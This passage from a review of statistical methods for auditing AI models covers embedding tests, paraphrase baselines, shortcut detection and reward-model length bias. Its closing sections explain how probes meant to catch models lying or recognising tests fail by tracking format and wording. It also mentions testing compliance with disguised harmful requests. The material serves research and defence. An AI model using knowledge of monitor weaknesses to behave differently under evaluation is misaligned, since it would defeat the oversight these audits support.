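This second share is not a type I error rate, because a harmless edit may really alter the distribution of answers, in which case rejection is correct. For example, some of the printed answers repeat the patient's name, so a new name changes the text even if the medical advice stays the same. An auditor should replace names with a neutral label before computing the similarities. As in the earlier tests, almost any edit will be significant with enough data.

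### How far the result depends on the embedding

Rauba and colleagues repeated the persona tests with other embeddings and, separately, with other measures of distance. The conclusions changed a great deal:

| Analysis | Significant medical roles (of 4) | Significant other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding: ada-002 | 0 | 3 |
| Embedding: Jasper, Stella or Kalm | 4 with each | 4 with each |
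| Distance: Jensen-Shannon | 0 | 2 |
| Distance: Wasserstein or Euclidean | 0 with each | 3 with each |
| Distance: energy (three versions) | 4 with each | 4 with each |

The ada-002 results match those for GPT-3.5 in the main study, but the apparent stability under medical roles disappears with any of the other three embeddings. The effect sizes are more consistent, and the child and comedian roles had the largest effects with each of those three. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign that the method captures real shifts in meaning. The table gives auditors who have to report a yes-or-no result a reason to fix the embedding and the distance in advance.

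An embedding may also fail to reflect an important change in an answer. Two answers that differ only in recommending 5 mg or 50 mg of a drug could get very similar embeddings. When the important part of an answer is a dose, a diagnosis or a refusal, the auditor should extract that part and compare it directly.

The results also depend on prompt length, but they do not follow a simple trend. No role had a significant effect in prompts of 800 or 900 tokens. At 600 tokens, three of the four medical roles had a significant effect and the comedian did not.

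### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

The test just described checks whether an edit changes the answers more than chance does. But replacing "he" with "she" also changes the wording, and even trivial rewording can change a language model's answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%.

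One proposal is to compare the effect of the edit under test with the effects of paraphrases that change about the same share of tokens. The shares need to match because heavier paraphrasing has larger effects. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%.

Yang and colleagues then revisited a study of 100 patient descriptions in which two Llama models appeared sensitive to gender and writing style. They tested four edits on three yes-or-no decisions, using five measures of change. Of the 120 tests against paraphrases, five were significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12. All five involved the smaller model and the addition of expressive language, such as exclamations, and no test of gender was significant.

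In a separate analysis, they compared the same edits with the models' random variation. The effect was significant in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, but 12 of those 14 were not significant in the comparison with paraphrases. A significant result from a test that allows only for random variation, such as the one by Rauba and colleagues, may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to wording.

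The 14.9% still matters to an auditor. The comparison shows only that gender terms have no more effect than other wording, so a clinic would still have a model whose answers change too easily. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a large effect. In a reanalysis of 70 decision scenarios, none of 14 demographic contrasts was significant against paraphrases, although one of the raw effects reached 1.00 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. That effect is not negligible, even if the data can't separate it from the effect of rewording.

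Paraphrases should shift answers in both directions, while bias against women should shift them mostly in one, so the direction of the shifts helps to tell the two apart. In 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, making the subject female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. Few cases were close to 50%, so gender swaps changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, and an audit that counted only changed answers would have found almost no effect of gender.

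### From one prompt to a population of prompts

Rauba and colleagues' p-value applies to one prompt and one edit, but an auditor usually wants to know about the prompts that users will send. The first step is to shuffle answers only within each prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025), on auditing ideological bias, adapts a test that draws $k$ answers to each of $n$ task prompts under each of two hidden instructions. In every permutation, the analyst takes each task prompt separately, pools its answers and splits them into two new groups. Shuffling across prompts would be wrong because answers about tax differ from answers about cooking for reasons unrelated to the instructions.

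A rejection then means that the instructions change the answers to at least one of these $n$ prompts. To generalise beyond them, the auditor should treat the prompts as the sample:

1. Draw $n$ prompts at random from the intended use, and make an edited version and a matched paraphrase of each.
2. For prompt $j$, measure how far the answers move under the edit, $d_j$, and under the paraphrase, $b_j$.
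3. Compute $D_j=d_j-b_j$, and test whether the average is above zero with a t-test or by resampling whole prompts.

Using the same number of answers for both versions also helps with divergences that never reach zero, because much of their excess cancels in the subtraction.

More prompts are usually worth more than more answers per prompt. Suppose an auditor measures how much a group term changes a chatbot's refusal rate. If the true change has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ between prompts, and one pair of answers adds random variation of $\sigma_w$, the standard error of the average over $n$ prompts with $k$ pairs each is

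$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}$$

With $\sigma_b=0.10$ and $\sigma_w=0.60$, 100 prompts with 100 pairs each give a standard error of 0.012. Using 1,000 prompts with ten pairs each takes the same number of queries but lowers the standard error to 0.007.

A safety standard may instead limit how often a model does something. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tests whether models comply with fewer than 40% of harmful requests after someone misspells them, turns them into role-play or translates them. The null hypothesis is a compliance rate of at least 40%, and the p-value is an exact binomial probability. If a model complied with 30 of 100 independently drawn requests, p would be about 0.025. Ten answers to each of ten requests would not be 100 independent cases.

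Audits that make many comparisons need many permutations. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares answers to reworded puzzles and corrects for all 320 comparisons by Holm's method, which applies the Bonferroni cut-off to the smallest p-value and progressively looser cut-offs to the rest. The strictest cut-off is 0.05/320 = 0.00016, only slightly above the smallest p-value that the paper's 10,000 permutations can give, which is about 0.0001.

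### Planted shortcuts and importance scores

Nobody knows for certain which inputs a real model uses, so researchers plant a shortcut in its training data and see whether an audit finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

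To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to new images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the planted class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class. This is the same kind of test as reversing the hospital flag, and it works because the researchers knew what to add.

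The study then tested whether explanation methods, which score how important inputs are but don't test whether the model uses them, would reveal the shortcut to someone who didn't already know about it. Heat maps of important pixels highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to the correct map was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But on tagged images, the maps from normal networks also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so they highlighted a tag that the network was ignoring. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur.

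Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a network for use. Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts gave networks that relied on shortcuts a median rating of 3 when shown any of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 when shown none. Among participants who had been told, the median fell to 2 only with the method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept the user names in advance.

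*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply, found that explanations contain significant information about whether a model relies on an unknown shortcut. The two results are compatible because a heat map can contain information that a person cannot read from it.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heat map of these mistakes cannot show the patch, because the images don't contain it. The researchers found the patch by tracing a mistaken prediction back to training images that influenced it.

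Later methods have done better in the settings their developers chose. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five sound cues, and the classifiers learned four of them. The method clearly identified three of those four, described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms.

Even a method that correctly measures which inputs a model uses doesn't show whether the model should use them. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) simulated traffic in which some objects should affect a self-driving car and others, the spurious ones, should not. An audit based only on how strongly each object influenced the planned route found most of the spurious objects, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were spurious. The rest included cars cutting into the lane, which should affect the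 route.

### Formal tests of shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, separate patterns in the data from patterns that a model uses. They work with text classifiers, including one that detects toxic comments. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short piece of code, so that a computer can check whether a text contains it. The tests come in three stages:

1. On one part of the data, Fisher's exact test checks whether each pattern is associated with a label, with Benjamini-Hochberg control of the false discovery rate. The association must hold again on a separate part.
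2. Among texts whose correct label is a different one, a further test checks whether the classifier still predicts the associated label more often when the pattern is present.
3. A language model edits the pattern out while keeping the meaning, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. A paired t-test then measures whether the probability of the associated label falls.

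One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" was associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but that alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. Of the ten patterns that reached the last stage, the tests confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data. The tests confirmed no patterns for classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative.

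When a text contains several patterns, the edit in the main version removes them together, so one pattern's effect can be mistaken for another's. Auditors should prefer the stricter version that Ravuru and Srivastava also ran for toxic comments, which removes one pattern and keeps the others.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) turns image heat maps into a formal test for shortcut learning. The method divides each image into regions and ranks them by importance to three networks: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the audited network's ranking is similar to the sex predictor's, the audited network may be using sex as a shortcut. A permutation test gives the p-value, but the evidence is still a correlation between rankings,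 and two networks can use different features in the same part of a chest X-ray.

Statistical tests can also miss shortcuts that a reader would recognise. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) audits criteria that seem to explain which of two texts people prefer. The researchers planted a meaningless token and a criterion that secretly tracked it. The criterion predicted preferences with an AUC of 0.70 overall but only 0.50 among items that matched on the token. The audit flagged this criterion and none of the 112 that measured real quality. But the statistics flagged only six of 68 criteria known to be irrelevant, and identifying the rest depended on a blind judgement of what each criterion meant.

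### Length and style in reward models

If a reward model prefers long responses, a language model trained on its scores will learn to write long responses. RM-Bench, a test set described in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), measures this preference using three versions of each good and bad response: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings. Pairing each good version with each bad one gives nine comparisons. A reward model that judges content does well on all nine, while one that relies on style does well when the good response is longer or more formatted and badly when the bad response is. The nine comparisons share the same content, so an auditor who tests this difference in accuracy should count them as one case.

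Fein and colleagues varied the length of answers to school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer averaging about 180 words, a correct answer averaging about 170 words, and a longer correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long. Judged by bootstrap intervals, all five models departed significantly from this. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

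The same study found that adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on such scores could encourage it to sound certain.

Using double rewrites, Reber and colleagues found smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggests, and they conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from poor measurement. Their results are compatible with those of Fein and colleagues, who tested different reward models and measured how often length changes which answer wins. Reber and colleagues measured the average change in score, where opposite effects on different prompts can cancel.

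A significant effect of length is not necessarily a fault. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which removing the link between length and reward made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. The paper also warns that reward models rely on several correlated features at once, so correcting one shifts training pressure to the others. After a model has been corrected for length, an auditor should repeat the tests for formatting, tone and confidence.

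### Probes that respond to the form of a prompt

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Safety researchers use probes to look for signs that a model is lying, or that it has recognised a prompt as a test and might behave better than usual. A probe used this way is also a model whose inputs need auditing.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate exam questions from ordinary chat requests, as earlier studies had. Exam questions also have a fixed format, so Devbunova rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the test items in conversational form. Rewriting chat requests in an academic tone without the format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

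A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted chat requests as tests and correctly classified all the conversational test items. However, the conversational test items all came from one data set and the chat requests from another, so the second probe may have learned to distinguish the sources rather than the purposes. These error rates come from constructed examples, without a formal statistical test, but a jump from 0% to 94.5% is large enough that one is hardly necessary.

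Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adds permutation controls. Each probe is a direction, computed by subtracting the average activations for prompts that sound like ordinary use from those for prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 directions. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, larger models appeared to recognise tests better with 21 of the directions and worse with the other 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed on this point, and both results lie within the range produced by varying the wording.

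The usual set of 400 prompts for scoring these probes is also flawed, because any direction that tracks surface wording can score well on it. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993, compared with about 0.515 after Noël shuffled the labels.

To find out how well a meaningless direction does, Noël took a published direction, which is an average of differences between paired activations, and flipped the sign of each difference at random:

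$$d(s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(a_i-b_i),\qquad s_i=\pm1$$

The published score is the best result from any layer of the model, so the control also has to search all the layers for each random direction. Directions with random signs reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211, while the random directions averaged 0.148 with one prompt format and 0.206 with another. The released code does not show which format the original study used. The published score is about two standard deviations above chance with the first format but indistinguishable from chance with the second. None of the four models scored more than two standard deviations above chance with both formats.

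Noël concludes that this measurement can't show whether models recognise tests. More test prompts would not help much, because most of the variation comes from how each model responds to each wording. Comparing models reliably would take at least nine or ten wordings, rather than the one currently used.

Lie detectors have similar problems. *Position* tested existing deception probes on honest texts with features that often accompany deception, and the probes frequently raised false alarms, for instance on sarcasm and recitation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and attributes their differences mainly to the training data, which determine how well a probe can separate lying from other features that varied with it. Before relying on such a probe, an auditor can test it with paired rewriting, changing the style of honest statements while keeping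 them honest and counting how often the probe flags them.
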